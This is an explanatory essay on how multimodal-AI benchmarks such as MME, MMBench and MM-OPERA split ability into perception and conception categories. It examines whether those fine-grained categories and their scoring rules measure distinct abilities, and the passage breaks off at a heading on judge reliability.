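# Perception and conception as categories for evaluating multimodal models, and whether fine-grained reasoning categories are valid

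## What are perception and conception, and what is a capability taxonomy?

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes images, and sometimes audio or video, as well as text. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test questions. Many benchmarks sort their questions by the ability each one is supposed to test, and this sorting scheme is called a capability taxonomy. The top level usually has two groups, perception and conception. Perception means extracting what is present in the input, such as objects, their attributes, written text and layout. Conception means using abstract concepts and knowledge to relate what is perceived. Other schemes call much the same group cognition or reasoning. The two groups are divided into narrower ones, such as recognition, logic and analogical reasoning, each with its own score. Evidence is needed to tell whether these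 scores measure different abilities, because naming a group of questions doesn't show that they test a distinct one.

### From image to answer

Most multimodal models have three parts. An image encoder, a network already trained on pictures, turns small patches of the image into vectors (lists of numbers). A small connecting network converts these vectors into the format a language model uses for text. The language model then takes the converted patches and the question and produces an answer one token at a time. A token is the unit a language model works with, and in text it is roughly a word or part of a word. Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba, has this design. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), its connecting network compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one visual token.

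*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) gives the same design in symbols. The encoder E maps an image x to patch vectors V = E(x), the connector P maps those to Z = P(V), and the language model processes Z alongside the question as if the patches were words. The language model had been trained only on text, and the experimenters trained only the connector, using triples of image, question and answer.

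Perception and conception do not always correspond to a multimodal model's encoder and language model, because some models have no separate encoder. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained matched families of models with and without one. In the models without an encoder, the early layers of the language model took over the encoding of the image, so a single network did both jobs. Vo's introductory book, *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), comes close to assigning perception to the encoder and conception to the language model when it describes nearly every multimodal model as encoding, reasoning and decoding, with the language model as the main reasoning engine. That description is fine as an introduction, but it does not reliably show where perception happens.

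Their results do hint that the two jobs differ. Models without an encoder needed more computation to do equally well on image data. The extra computation was close to zero for science and mathematics problems, where the picture is often a simple diagram and the rest is language, and much larger for captions and for reading text in images. This difference was measured in prediction error during training, not in benchmark scores, but one would expect it if looking and reasoning put separate demands on a model.

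### Items, categories and scores

An item is one test question, together with its image or images and its scoring rule. In MMBench, a widely used benchmark from Liu, Duan and colleagues (2023), each item consists of a question, two to four answer choices, an image and the correct choice. A category is a named group of items that designers believe test the same ability. MMBench has 20 categories at its finest level, from object localization to social reasoning, with at least 125 items in each and 3,217 in total.

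The category score is usually just the share of its items that a model gets right. If category c has n items, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is

S(c) = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ) / n.

Some benchmarks award partial credit, so y is a number of points. With 125 items and a score of 60%, the standard error from the choice of items alone is a little over four percentage points, so a three-point gap between two categories means very little.

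That formula doesn't include the named ability, which comes in earlier, when a person assigns an item to category c. For MMBench, the team wrote ten to twenty example questions for each ability, and student volunteers then expanded the set using the ability's definition, taking most of their material from the internet. This is a sensible way to build a test, but the label on a score reflects the ability the question writers had in mind, and a model may well reach the answer some other way.

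### An armadillo and a piece of Kevlar

*MM-OPERA* (Huang, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of association puzzles, includes an example that uses both abilities. A model receives one picture of an armadillo and one of Kevlar fabric and has to explain what connects them. The expected answer is that both provide protection. To reach it, the model has to do roughly the following.

| | What the model must see | What it must know or infer |
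|---|---|---|
| Armadillo | A small four-legged animal with hard, banded plates over its back | The animal is an armadillo; the plates are a kind of armour |
| Kevlar | A tightly woven cloth, often yellow | The cloth is Kevlar; manufacturers put it in bulletproof vests |
| The pair | Nothing further | Plates and vest do the same job, and this is a better link than a shared colour or pattern |

Huang and colleagues call each step in such a chain a hop and suggest that this one might take four. The four hops could run from the armadillo to its plates to protection, and from Kevlar to body armour to protection.

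If a model mistakes the cloth for ordinary canvas, it will probably miss the link even though nothing was wrong with its reasoning. If it mistakes the armadillo for a pangolin, another armoured animal, it has also made a recognition error, but it will very likely still give the right answer. A single right or wrong mark on this item therefore doesn't show which of the two abilities produced it.

The first row of the table is also hard to classify, because naming the animal could count as seeing or as knowing. Nobody can identify an armadillo without having learned what armadillos are, which suggests knowledge. Huang and colleagues nevertheless put fine-grained identification of objects under perception. Most designers would do the same, and the choice is reasonable, but it isn't the only one possible.

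### Percept and concept

William James's *Some Problems of Philosophy* (1911) uses "percept" for what the senses deliver and "concept" for what thought makes of it. James held that percepts are continuous and run into one another, while concepts are discrete and each has only its own meaning. In his account, attention picks objects out of the flow of sensation and conception names them, so we divide one unbroken view into "beach", "sea" and "cliff".

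James traced both the contrast and a ranking of its two sides back to the Greeks. Plato treated perceptual knowledge as mere opinion and conceptual knowledge as real knowledge, and benchmark papers that describe conception as "higher-order" processing keep something of this ranking. Kant made the two sides depend on each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Kant's Theory of Judgment* quotes his line that thoughts without content are empty and "intuitions without concepts are blind", where an intuition is roughly what the senses supply. James agreed that knowledge needs both, and wrote that sensation and thought "are mingled, but they vary independently". In current terms, he claimed that the two are separable, so individuals can differ in one without a matching difference in the other. The same claim could serve as a hypothesis about AI models.

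Psychologists and philosophers still argue about where the border lies, and some doubt that there is one. Firestone and Scholl (2016), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, start from the everyday difference between seeing a red apple and thinking about one. Illusions illustrate the difference, because one line can still look longer than another after a viewer has measured both and found them equal. Yet Firestone and Scholl counted more than 175 papers since 1995 reporting that beliefs, desires or bodily states change what people see, for example that wearing a heavy backpack makes hills look steeper. They argue that a few recurring flaws in method undermine all of these studies. Their opponents think the same studies show that the line between seeing and thinking is blurred or does not exist.

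Block (2023), in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, takes a position between them. He accepts that thought often influences perception but still defends a real border between the two, based on the kind of representation each uses. On his account, perception is by nature picture-like and does not use concepts, while cognition involves capacities for reasoning, planning and propositional thought, which can be true or false. His view is useful for benchmarks because it allows two abilities to be distinct even if they constantly influence each other.

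Block also discusses recognition, which was hard to classify in the armadillo example. People with associative agnosia can often copy a drawing well without knowing what it depicts. A patient may fail to recognise a dog by sight, yet recognise one by touch and know what a dog is. Block concludes that some recognition belongs to vision itself, since these patients have kept their basic vision and their concepts but lost something in between. He thinks this is true of recognising faces, but probably not baseball bats or CD cases, where people see the shapes and colours and judge what the object is. It is unclear which group armadillos belong to.

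Others object to the division itself. Hill, in *On Block's delineation of the border between seeing and thinking* (2024), replies that much of cognition also depends on picture-like representations. Goldstone and Barsalou (1998), in *Reuniting perception and conception*, argued that even abstract rules are based in perceptual processes, and that perceptual similarity adapts over time to conceptual needs. Clarke and Beck (2023), in *Border Disputes*, review five proposals for drawing the border and the case for abolishing it. They point out that a boundary can be messy and still exist, just as Canada and the United States are different countries even if nobody can say which one owns a particular pebble.

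None of this settles the question for AI models, which might separate perception from conception more or less cleanly than people do. But designers cannot rely on psychology for a settled distinction. When Liu and colleagues or Huang and colleagues appeal to human cognition to justify their top-level split, they are relying on one side of an unresolved debate.

### What the categories are for

Designers have practical reasons to sort items into categories that don't depend on the philosophical debate. Liu and colleagues complained that older datasets reported how well a model did on a task but gave little insight into its finer abilities, so developers got too little feedback about what to improve. A breakdown by category is meant to show, for example, that a model identifies objects well but handles spatial relations badly, which helps a developer decide what to train next. It also lets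 buyers and researchers compare models that have the same total score but different strengths. Categories can improve coverage too, because a team that must fill twenty of them with similar numbers of items is less likely to end up with a test made mostly of items that were easy to collect.

A taxonomy can be good enough for one of these uses and inadequate for another. Coverage requires very little of the categories. If "functional links" and "causal connections" turned out to measure one ability, a benchmark containing both would still have a good spread of questions. Diagnosis requires more, because a low score has to indicate a specific weakness. Training decisions require the most. A team that responds to a low perception score by retraining the connector between encoder and language model assumes that the fault lies in what reaches the language model. If the items were hard for some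 other reason, the money spent on retraining is wasted.

### Two meanings of "hierarchy"

Papers on these benchmarks often call their taxonomies hierarchical, and the word covers two different ideas.

A classification tree has tiers, each with finer groupings than the one above it, as "armadillo" is finer than "mammal". MMBench divides perception and reasoning (tier L-1) into six groups (L-2) and then into twenty (L-3). MM-OPERA has tiers of two, six and thirteen groups. The tiers don't indicate which abilities come first or are harder.

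Stages belong to a claimed order of processing in which later abilities depend on earlier ones. Clarke and Beck describe a theory of this kind for human vision, where early mechanisms analyse the light on the retina and pass their results to others that identify more abstract things. Liu and colleagues' definitions in MMBench also suggest stages, since they describe perception as gathering information and reasoning as drawing conclusions from it. The order is not strict even in people. Block notes that high-level perception depends largely on low-level perception but can also bypass it. For example, fearful faces can activate the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, by a pathway that skips early visual cortex.

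Huang and colleagues conflate the two ideas. They write that their three tiers "progress from basic perception to complex conceptual reasoning", and that the progression from L-1 to L-3 mirrors human cognitive development. But their tree already has conception at L-1, next to perception, and its L-3 categories include visual similarity (likeness of shape, colour or texture), which is a very basic form of perception. Any progression in the scheme runs across the tree, from the perception branch to the conception branch.

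The mix-up matters because the two claims need different evidence, and either could be true without the other. Defending the tree requires showing that items in one branch belong together, whereas the stages need evidence that trouble with an earlier ability causes trouble with a later one.

In psychological testing, a construct is the unobserved ability that a test's designers want to measure, such as analogical reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of that construct. Suppose a developer gives a model sharper copies of the same images, changes nothing else, and finds that its analogical-reasoning score rises by ten points. The model has not become better at analogy, so the old score partly measured how well it could make out the images.

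## How do benchmark designers divide multimodal ability?

*MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), one of the first broad benchmarks for multimodal models, scores each model separately on perception and cognition. Later designers renamed these groups and added finer ones, but most kept some version of the split. They disagree about which tasks belong in each group, so perception scores from different benchmarks can measure quite different abilities.

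### MME, where the practice began

Fu and colleagues defined perception as recognising specific objects, including their presence, number, position and colour. They defined cognition as combining what the model perceives with the knowledge in its language model to work out a more complex answer. They considered it obvious that perception is "the premise" of cognition, so their division treated the two as successive stages from the start.

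They wrote 14 subtasks. Ten of them test perception:

- the existence, count, position and colour of common objects;
- the identity of film posters, celebrities, scenes, landmarks and artworks;
- reading text in an image.

The other four test cognition through common sense, simple arithmetic, Chinese-to-English translation and reading computer code. In one common-sense item, the model sees a down jacket and has to decide whether it suits cold weather.

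Each image in MME comes with two yes-or-no questions, one whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no. A subtask's score is the percentage of questions the model answers correctly plus the percentage of images for which it answers both correctly. The maximum is therefore 200 points per subtask, 2,000 for perception and 800 for cognition. Random guessing would score about 50 + 25 = 75 points per subtask, or 750 for perception, so a perception score of 1,000 is only 250 points above chance. Three of the four cognition subtasks have only 20 images each, and failing both questions on one of those images lowers the subtask score by 10 points. *A Survey on Benchmarks of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) credits MME as the first comprehensive benchmark of its kind, but adds that the early benchmarks were so small that their statistics were unstable.

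Half of the perception score comes from posters, celebrities, scenes, landmarks and artworks. Fu and colleagues wrote that these subtasks are "more about testing the knowledge resources" of a model. As a result, the score badly understated how well GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model at the time, could see. GPT-4V came tenth of 30 models on perception, with 1,409 points, and scored zero on celebrities. It had almost certainly refused to name real people, since Liu and colleagues found that about three quarters of its refusals on MMBench concerned celebrities. On existence, count, position, colour and text reading alone, GPT-4V comes second, with 780 of 1,000 points, slightly ahead of WeMM, the model that led the official perception ranking.

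Researchers still use these older schemes. *Mitigating Mask Prior Drift and Positional Attention Collapse* (2026) uses both MME and MMBench and repeats their definitions. *Test-Time Latent Computation to Improve Visual Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports results on MME and MMStar. It focuses on visual perception but gives the MME result as one overall score, which doesn't show whether perception or cognition improved.

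### Where the later divisions come from

In MMBench, Liu and colleagues kept perception and called the other part reasoning. Twelve of the twenty categories fall under perception, in three groups. Coarse perception covers the whole image: its style, scene, mood, quality and topic. One fine-grained group covers single objects, including their location and attributes, and the other covers comparing several objects or identifying an action. The eight reasoning categories also form three groups. Attribute reasoning covers what a thing is for, its physical properties or a person's job. Relation reasoning covers social, physical and natural relations, such as predator and prey. Logic reasoning covers charts, code and predictions of what will happen next. The appeal to human cognition supports only the split between perception and reasoning, and the designers chose the six groups and twenty categories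 themselves.

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) introduced MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 items, with 250 for each of six "core capabilities", which divide further into 18 narrower ones. The six include coarse perception, fine-grained perception and mathematics, and there is no overall perception score. The designers selected items from earlier benchmarks, removed many that language models could answer without the image, and reviewed the rest by hand. Despite this careful selection, MMStar still relies on the earlier question writers' ideas about which ability each question tests.

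In *MLLM-Bench*, Ge, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out that no standard framework existed for multimodal models and adopted the revised Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify learning goals. The taxonomy runs from remembering through understanding, applying, analysing and evaluating to creating. Ge and colleagues replaced remembering with perception and divided 42 capabilities among the six levels, with ten questions per capability. They also wrote that each level builds on the previous ones.

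That claim is hard to believe given what is on each level. Object counting and localization are at level three, above joke and meme understanding at level two, but a model doesn't need to understand jokes to count objects. Judging image quality is at level five, while Liu and colleagues treat it as coarse perception. Bloom's taxonomy was made for teaching goals, where it makes sense to remember a fact before applying it, and it doesn't seem to transfer well to vision. Differences between levels may also partly reflect who wrote the questions, because one volunteer collected all 70 perception items and other volunteers collected the other levels.

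Liu, Ying and colleagues (2024) took stages more seriously than anyone else in this group when they designed *ConvBench*. They wanted to trace each wrong answer to its source, which a single score doesn't allow, so they built 577 conversations, each with three questions about one image. The first question tests perception, the second reasoning and the third creativity, and the later questions build on the earlier ones. This sequence is meant to mimic human cognition. The team wrote the questions first, starting from an existing collection called VisIT-Bench, and then grouped them into finer categories, 215 kinds of task in all.

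This design lets the team replace a model's first answer with a correct one that humans have checked. This replacement raised reasoning scores by about 11 percentage points on average. The score is the share of comparisons in which a language model preferred the tested model's answer to a reference answer. The increase supports the team's view that poor perception damages later answers. The size of the effect is less certain, because the judging model also saw the correct first answer and may have rated the rest of the conversation higher because of it.

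Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) designed *UNO-Bench* to test models that take sound and video as well as images. They divided ability into perception and reasoning based on their own experience of evaluating models, without appealing to psychology. They subdivided these into seven perception abilities and six reasoning abilities, with 44 task types.

Chervyakov, Isaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures*, analysed the skill lists of earlier benchmarks and merged them into a tree with five tiers. Their benchmark, MERA Multi, has 18 datasets in Russian. They put knowledge at the top of the tree, alongside perception and reasoning. Recognising famous things fits more naturally in this tree than in MME, because a designer no longer has to classify it as either perception or reasoning.

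Chervyakov and colleagues also label each MERA Multi task with all the relevant skills, instead of the usual single label. One task can involve identifying objects, reading text and explaining why something happened. *MM-Vet* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) had earlier done something similar with six capabilities: recognition, text reading, knowledge, language generation, spatial awareness and mathematics. It tested 16 combinations of these. Under such a scheme, the armadillo and Kevlar puzzle would get at least the recognition and knowledge labels, which together describe it better than either does alone.

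| Scheme | Top division | Finer categories | Source of the division | Tiers or stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME | Perception, cognition | 14 subtasks | Designers' own definitions | Stages claimed in passing |
| MMBench | Perception, reasoning | 6, then 20 | Human cognition for the top split; designers' choice below it | Three tiers; stages implied |
| MMStar | Six core capabilities | 18 | Existing benchmarks | Two tiers |
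| MLLM-Bench | Six cognitive levels | 42 | Educational taxonomy | Two tiers; stages claimed |
| ConvBench | Perception, reasoning, creativity | 215 | Human cognition for the top split; the questions themselves below it | Stages built into each conversation |
| UNO-Bench | Perception, reasoning | 13, then 44 | Designers' experience | Three tiers |
| MERA Multi | Knowledge, perception, reasoning | Five-tier skill tree over 18 datasets | Earlier benchmarks' skill lists | Five tiers |

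These teams drew up all seven divisions before they had any model scores to check them against. A designer could instead derive categories from the behaviour of models, for instance by giving a large pool of items to many models and grouping the items that the same models tend to fail.

### Three tasks in five schemes

Most designers want to include attribute recognition, emotional or social understanding, and judging spatial relations. Five of the schemes classify these tasks as follows.

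| | Attribute recognition | Emotional and social understanding | Spatial relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME | Perception (colour) | No subtask | Perception (position) |
| MMBench | Perception | Perception for emotion; reasoning for social relations | Perception for relative position; reasoning for 3D relations |
| MLLM-Bench | Understanding | Understanding for emotion; analyzing for social relations | Applying |
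| ConvBench | Perception for recognising colours; reasoning for questions about them | Perception for facial expressions; reasoning for human emotion | Mostly reasoning |
| UNO-Bench | Perception | Perception for emotion; reasoning for social relations | Perception and reasoning |

Benchmark designers classify attribute recognition differently, even though an attribute such as the colour of a shirt seems clearly perceptual. Chen, Hu and colleagues count recognising colour, size and material as perception, while Ge and colleagues put attribute recognition one level up, under understanding. Their sample item partly supports this choice. It shows a toucan and asks for a description that would help other people recognise the animal, so the model has to see colours and also choose the features that matter, above all the large colourful bill.

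Their perception level, though, contains an item that most people would find much harder. The model sees a mushroom and has to name it and say whether it is edible. The expected answer is that it is *Galerina marginata* and that nobody should eat it. A person with good eyesight who knew nothing about fungi would fail this perception item but could describe the toucan well.

Designers agree more about emotion and social life. Where a scheme has both, they mostly treat reading an emotion as perception, or at least as a lower level, and inferring a relationship as something higher. This makes sense because a smile is more directly visible than a family relationship. But the distinction is not sharp. One of MMBench's social items asks whether two people are more likely to be father and daughter or husband and wife, and a model may answer from apparent age alone. MMBench also places an emotional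 case under logic reasoning, where the model should predict that someone whose face turns serious is about to get angry.

Benchmarks differ most in where they place spatial relations. MME counts them as perception, MLLM-Bench as applying and ConvBench mostly as reasoning, while MMBench and UNO-Bench place them under both perception and reasoning. Suppose a model identifies objects and colours well but confuses left and right. This confusion would lower its perception score in MME but not in MLLM-Bench, whose perception level covers only the recognition of objects, text, actions, symbols, food and landmarks. Two developers could therefore agree on everything the model got right and wrong but disagree about whether it has a perception problem.

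How a benchmark categorises tasks can also change how good a real model looks at each ability. In Liu and colleagues' results, GPT-4V averages 74.3% over the three perception groups and 72.5% over the three reasoning groups, if each group counts equally, so it appears about equally good at both. Its best group is attribute reasoning, at 85.3%. A designer could reasonably move that group to perception, because answering "What is this object for?" mostly requires recognising the object, ConvBench treats identifying someone's profession as a perception task, and Fu and colleagues had already counted knowledge of films and artworks as perception. With the same answers, GPT-4V would then average 77.1% on perception and 66.1% on reasoning, so the gap would grow from about 2 points to 11 and the model would seem to have a reasoning problem.

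### The jingle and jangle fallacies

Psychologists have had this kind of trouble with tests of intelligence and personality, and they named two of the mistakes about a century ago. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two measures test the same thing because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that they test different things because their names differ.

Emotion is a clear case of jingle. In MMBench, "Image Emotion" is the mood that a whole picture conveys, such as cold, cheerful or oppressive, even if the picture contains no people. In UNO-Bench, "Emotion Recognition" means telling what a person or an animal feels from the tone and pitch of a voice. A model without audio input could do very well on the MMBench category but could not attempt the UNO-Bench one. Averaging the two into an "emotion score" would combine results for different abilities.

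"Perception" carries the same risk on a larger scale. In MME it includes naming artworks. In UNO-Bench it includes summarising long recordings and working out whom a pronoun refers to, which many people would call language comprehension. "Understanding" is also used inconsistently. *Surveying the MLLM Landscape* (2024) groups it with perception and separates both from cognition and reasoning, whereas Ge and colleagues put it on a separate level above perception.

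UNO-Bench has an example of jangle, in which two nearly indistinguishable task types have different names. Chen, Hu and colleagues define "Spatial Relationship" as determining how people or objects are related in space, and classify it as perception. They define "Relative Position" as determining the relative position, direction or angle of objects in space, and classify it as reasoning. A question about whether the dog is to the left of the sofa would fit either definition. If a model improved at such questions, its perception and reasoning scores could both rise, making an improvement in one ability look like an improvement in two.

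MMBench's sample items include counting the apples and bananas in a picture, which it classes as object localization, a kind of perception, and counting the tennis balls on a racket, which it classes as physical relations, a kind of reasoning. The tennis question also requires the model to notice which balls are on the racket, but that seems too slight a difference to justify putting the two items in different top-level categories.

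Similar definitions suggest jangle but don't prove it. The Relative Position items may involve harder geometry than the Spatial Relationship items, which could justify the separate names. Comparing the scores of many models on both sets would test this. If the models rank almost identically on both, and no training method improves scores on one set without the other, there is little reason to report them separately.

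### The case for sorting items anyway

The designers' schemes have some of the practical benefits that categories are meant to bring.

Chervyakov and colleagues use their taxonomy to check coverage. They describe it as a map that makes gaps visible once every dataset has a place on it. For example, the knowledge part of the map has image and video datasets for ethics but no audio datasets, and it has only image datasets for expert knowledge. Anyone planning the next version can use these gaps to decide which datasets to build.

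Categories also make a benchmark easier to understand, since few people will read thousands of items but most can read a list of twenty category names. A company that wants a model to process invoices can check the scores for reading text and for understanding structured images such as tables, and ignore the score for recognizing celebrities.

Narrow categories have been fairly useful for diagnosing models' weaknesses. Liu and colleagues compared three proprietary models with the best model trained only on open data. The proprietary models were clearly better at understanding code, tables, diagrams and layouts, and at questions that require outside knowledge, but they had no advantage on the other abilities. The team also found that even the best models did poorly on brightness and sharpness, structured images and spatial relations. Developers can act on these findings, for instance by adding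 diagrams to the training data. Reporting only the top-level split would have hidden much of this, because the questions that required outside knowledge included both celebrity recognition, a perception category, and physical property reasoning.

The broad labels are less useful for deciding what to fix. Liu and colleagues also compared three versions of LLaVA, an open model, that had the same image encoder and multimodal training data but different language models. They concluded that a stronger language model improved every group of abilities, especially reasoning. Their figures support the first claim better than the second. Between the versions with the weakest and strongest language models, the three perception groups gained about 9 points on average, and so did the three reasoning groups. Logic and relation reasoning each gained 13 points, while attribute reasoning gained less than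 one. This is weak evidence on its own because it comes from a single family of models. Still, a developer who responded to a low perception score by working only on the image encoder would have missed the gain of about 9 points from changing the language model.

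## How does a thirteen-category scheme produce its scores?

MM-OPERA, the benchmark with the armadillo and Kevlar puzzle, divides perception and conception into thirteen fine categories. Huang and colleagues presented it at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in late 2025, and their paper gives enough detail to trace a score from the category definitions to the final percentage. Each answer gets one overall mark, which appears to count in several categories at once, and this limits what the category scores can show.

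### The thirteen categories

| Top level | Group | Category | What links the items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Recognition | Visual Similarity | Shape, colour, texture or appearance |
| | | Semantic Object | Recognised objects, including fine-grained identification |
| | Context | Contextual Sensory Cues | Tone, lighting and spatial layout |
| | | Scene Contextualization | The atmosphere and purpose of a scene |
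| | | Abstract Interpretation | Abstract concepts and symbolic patterns |
| | Interaction | Social Insight | Emotions and interactions between people |
| | | Relational Perception | Spatial and logical relationships between objects |
| Conception | Logic | Functional Links | Functional relationships between concepts |
| | | Causal Connections | Cause and effect |
| | Semantic | Thematic Links | A common theme or context |
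| | | Cultural Reference | Cultural knowledge |
| | Reasoning | Hierarchical Association | Abstract concepts and concrete cases of them |
| | | Analogical Reasoning | Similar structures, features or patterns |

Some of these placements are surprising. Huang and colleagues define conception as handling "abstract, knowledge-driven associations", yet they put Abstract Interpretation under perception. Relational Perception includes logical relationships, although Logic is a group under conception. Visual Similarity and Analogical Reasoning are on opposite sides of the top division, but both cover features that two things share, so an annotator could defend either label for a zebra and a striped shirt.

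### Two kinds of puzzle

Both of MM-OPERA's tasks derive from the Remote Associates Test, which psychologists have used since the 1960s to study creativity. The test presents three seemingly unrelated items and asks for a fourth that connects them. Huang and colleagues wanted longer chains of reasoning than the test usually requires. They also wanted free-form answers, because a list of options can steer a model towards a link it would not have found otherwise.

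Remote-Item Association (RIA) has 8,021 items. The model receives two things, usually pictures, as in the armadillo puzzle. It describes each one, names the relation between them and explains it in one to five sentences.

In-Context Association (ICA) has 3,476 items and works like an analogy with its last term missing. In one item, the first two pictures show a bald eagle and a basketball game, and the third shows a lion. The eagle is a symbol of the United States, where basketball began, and the lion is a symbol of England, where football began. The model should therefore propose a football game as the fourth picture.

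The 11,497 items are not all independent puzzles. Each set of four ICA pictures yields four questions, with a different picture missing each time, so the 3,476 ICA items come from 869 sets. Many RIA items also repeat a pair of concepts with new pictures, and Huang and colleagues say only that "over 25%" have a unique pair. The scores are therefore less precise than they would be with 11,497 independent items, but it is hard to say by how much. In their paper's checklist, Huang and colleagues say they left out error bars because of the inherent uncertainty in language models, but that uncertainty seems to be more a reason to include them.

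### Who chose the labels

As with MMBench, a core team wrote seed examples for each category and student volunteers expanded the set. The volunteers adapted about a third of the questions and reference answers from the Remote Associates Test and another 4% from a picture-based version of it. They found most of the images online. The team used a tracking system to see which areas had too few items.

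Two volunteers who had not worked on an item then checked it for clarity, relevance, plausible reasoning, formatting and safe images. Core researchers reviewed it again, and five of them rated its difficulty and settled disagreements by discussion. The team dropped about 5% of items as too trivial or too obscure.

This process improved the items but did not catch every error. One published ICA item pairs a C major chord with a picture of someone looking, because "C" sounds like "see". The reference answer then pairs G major with "glee", wrongly claiming that "G" and "glee" sound the same. In another example, which the team gave to the grading model as guidance, the reference answer says the Eiffel Tower opened in 1886 instead of 1889.

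An item can have several category labels. Huang and colleagues print the labels for eight items, including these five:

| Item | Intended link | Perception labels | Conception labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A face made of Oreo cookies; a castle whose parts form a QR code | Hidden symbols | Relational Perception | Causal Connections, Thematic Links, Hierarchical Association |
| A centaur; a calendar for May and June | Sagittarius is opposite Gemini in the zodiac | Relational Perception | Causal Connections, Thematic Links, Hierarchical Association |
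| Stinky tofu; a skunk | Unpleasant smell | Semantic Object | Thematic Links, Cultural Reference |
| C major and "see"; G major and "glee" | Words that sound like notes | Abstract Interpretation, Semantic Object | Causal Connections, Analogical Reasoning |
| A peach basket and a basketball hoop; a phonograph and a speaker | Old equipment evolving into new | Relational Perception, Semantic Object | "Causal Reasoning", Functional Links |

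Several of these labels are hard to defend. The cookie face and castle item, the zodiac item, and the musical note pun involve no causal connection. The peach basket item is clearly an analogy, as every ICA item is by design, but it lacks the Analogical Reasoning label. Its "Causal Reasoning" label is not one of the thirteen categories and presumably means Causal Connections. Eight examples can't show how common such labels are in the whole dataset, but the team chose these eight to publish.

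Huang and colleagues write that they constructed and revised all the labels by hand for consistency. They report no agreement statistic for the category labels in the paper, its appendices or their project page, so there is no published evidence that a second group of volunteers would have chosen the same labels.

Multiple labels also mean that a mistake in perception may lower a model's scores for conception, and better labelling would not solve this. When shown the cookie face and the castle, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, missed the QR code and said that creativity linked the two pictures. Its answer got 2 points out of 4. Huang and colleagues don't explain how they calculate category averages, but since each answer has only one overall mark, that 2 presumably counts in all four of the item's categories. Three of them are conceptual, although the model's first mistake was perceptual.

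All eight published items have both perception and conception labels. If the same is true of the whole dataset, the average score over all items with a perception label would equal the average over all items with a conception label. The fine categories can still have different averages, but only because they cover different sets of items.

### Marking an answer from 0 to 4

An LLM judge, a language model that grades free-form answers, does the marking. It reads the tested model's answer and a reference answer but doesn't see the pictures. The reference is a guide to quality, so a different link can still earn full marks if it is equally insightful. The judge uses this scale:

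- 4 points for an accurate, consistent answer as insightful as the reference;
- 3 points for a reasonable answer that is incomplete or lacks a key insight;
- 2 points for a somewhat relevant answer that is too broad or shallow;
- 1 point for a vague or uncertain answer, including "I don't know";
- 0 points for an answer with factual errors or fabrications.

The main measure, the score rate, is the average mark as a percentage of 4. Weak answers also earn marks, so the score rate is not the share of correct answers, though it is easy to misread that way. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would get 25%, and one that always offered a bland but relevant link would get 50%. A score rate of 60% means an average mark of 2.4, slightly above the 2 given for a bland but relevant link.

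The scale also rewards guessing. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small and fast Google model, scored 55.9% on RIA, while the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45.3%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to caution. In a sample of items, Pro got 1 point on nearly 20%, often for calling the pictures unrelated, while Flash got 1 point on fewer than 10%. Caution probably explains only a small part of the gap, which was over 10 percentage points. Replacing Pro's extra refusals with bland answers worth 2 points would have raised its score by about 2.5 percentage points.

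Huang and colleagues also report the share of answers that score 4 and the share that score at least 3. They treat the difference as a measure of divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas. But that difference is the share of answers that score exactly 3, the score the judge gives incomplete answers. A model could increase it by leaving out the key point more often, so it is a poor measure of creativity.

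### A second score for the reasoning

Two answers can get the same mark for different reasoning, so Huang and colleagues added a score for the path. The judge first rewrites an answer as a chain of hops. It then rates each hop t on three things. Reasonableness, R, is how logical the step is, and distinctiveness, D, is how specific its concepts are. Both range from 0 to 1. Knowledgeability, K, is 1 if the step draws on real domain knowledge and 0 if it doesn't. The quality of the hop is

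sₜ = αRₜDₜ + (1 − α)Kₜ,

and the score for a path with n hops is

Sᵣ = s₁δ + s₂δ² + … + sₙδⁿ.

The team set both α and δ to 0.9. A hop with R = 0.8, D = 0.7 and K = 1 then has a quality of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.604. Without the domain knowledge (K = 0), its quality would be 0.504, so knowledge has little effect on this score.

Since δ is less than 1, each hop counts for less than the one before it. But every hop with quality above zero still adds to the total, and nothing is subtracted. This contradicts Huang and colleagues, who write that the discount favours "efficient and precise reasoning paths" and add in their conference slides that it penalises overly long or convoluted reasoning.

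| Hops | Path score if every hop has quality 0.604 | Quality per hop needed to equal two perfect hops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | Impossible |
| 2 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.47 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 1.87 | 0.55 |

A model that takes four mediocre steps can therefore outscore one that makes the same connection in two perfect steps. Precision counts, because R and D raise the quality of each step, but taking fewer steps lowers the score.

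In one of the judge's own worked examples, a less specific answer would outscore the reference because its path is longer. One picture shows bread and wine, the other shows the number 12, and the reference link is the Last Supper. The sample answer gives the vaguer link of Christian symbolism, going from bread and wine to the Eucharist to Christianity, and from 12 to the apostles to Christianity. The example gives all four hops perfect ratings, for a path score of 3.10 if the hops count in sequence. The reference path needs only three hops, so it would score 2.44 even with perfect ratings.

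This weakens the team's evidence for the path score. They compared the score with the 0-to-4 mark on 100 paths and described two answers that both earned a 4 but had path scores of 1.3 and 1.8. They interpreted the gap as a difference in reasoning quality, but one extra hop could also produce it. With a quality of 0.75 per hop, two hops score 1.28 and three score 1.83. Dividing the path score by the sum of its weights, δ + δ² + … + δⁿ, would fix this, because paths with equally good hops would then score the same at any length.

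The team applied this score to nine models, using 500 items from each task. All nine averaged above 1.1 on RIA and below 0.7 on ICA. Path length probably contributes to this gap too. Most RIA answers had two hops, while the judge could extract none from many ICA answers, and a path with no hops scores zero.

### How reliable are the judges?

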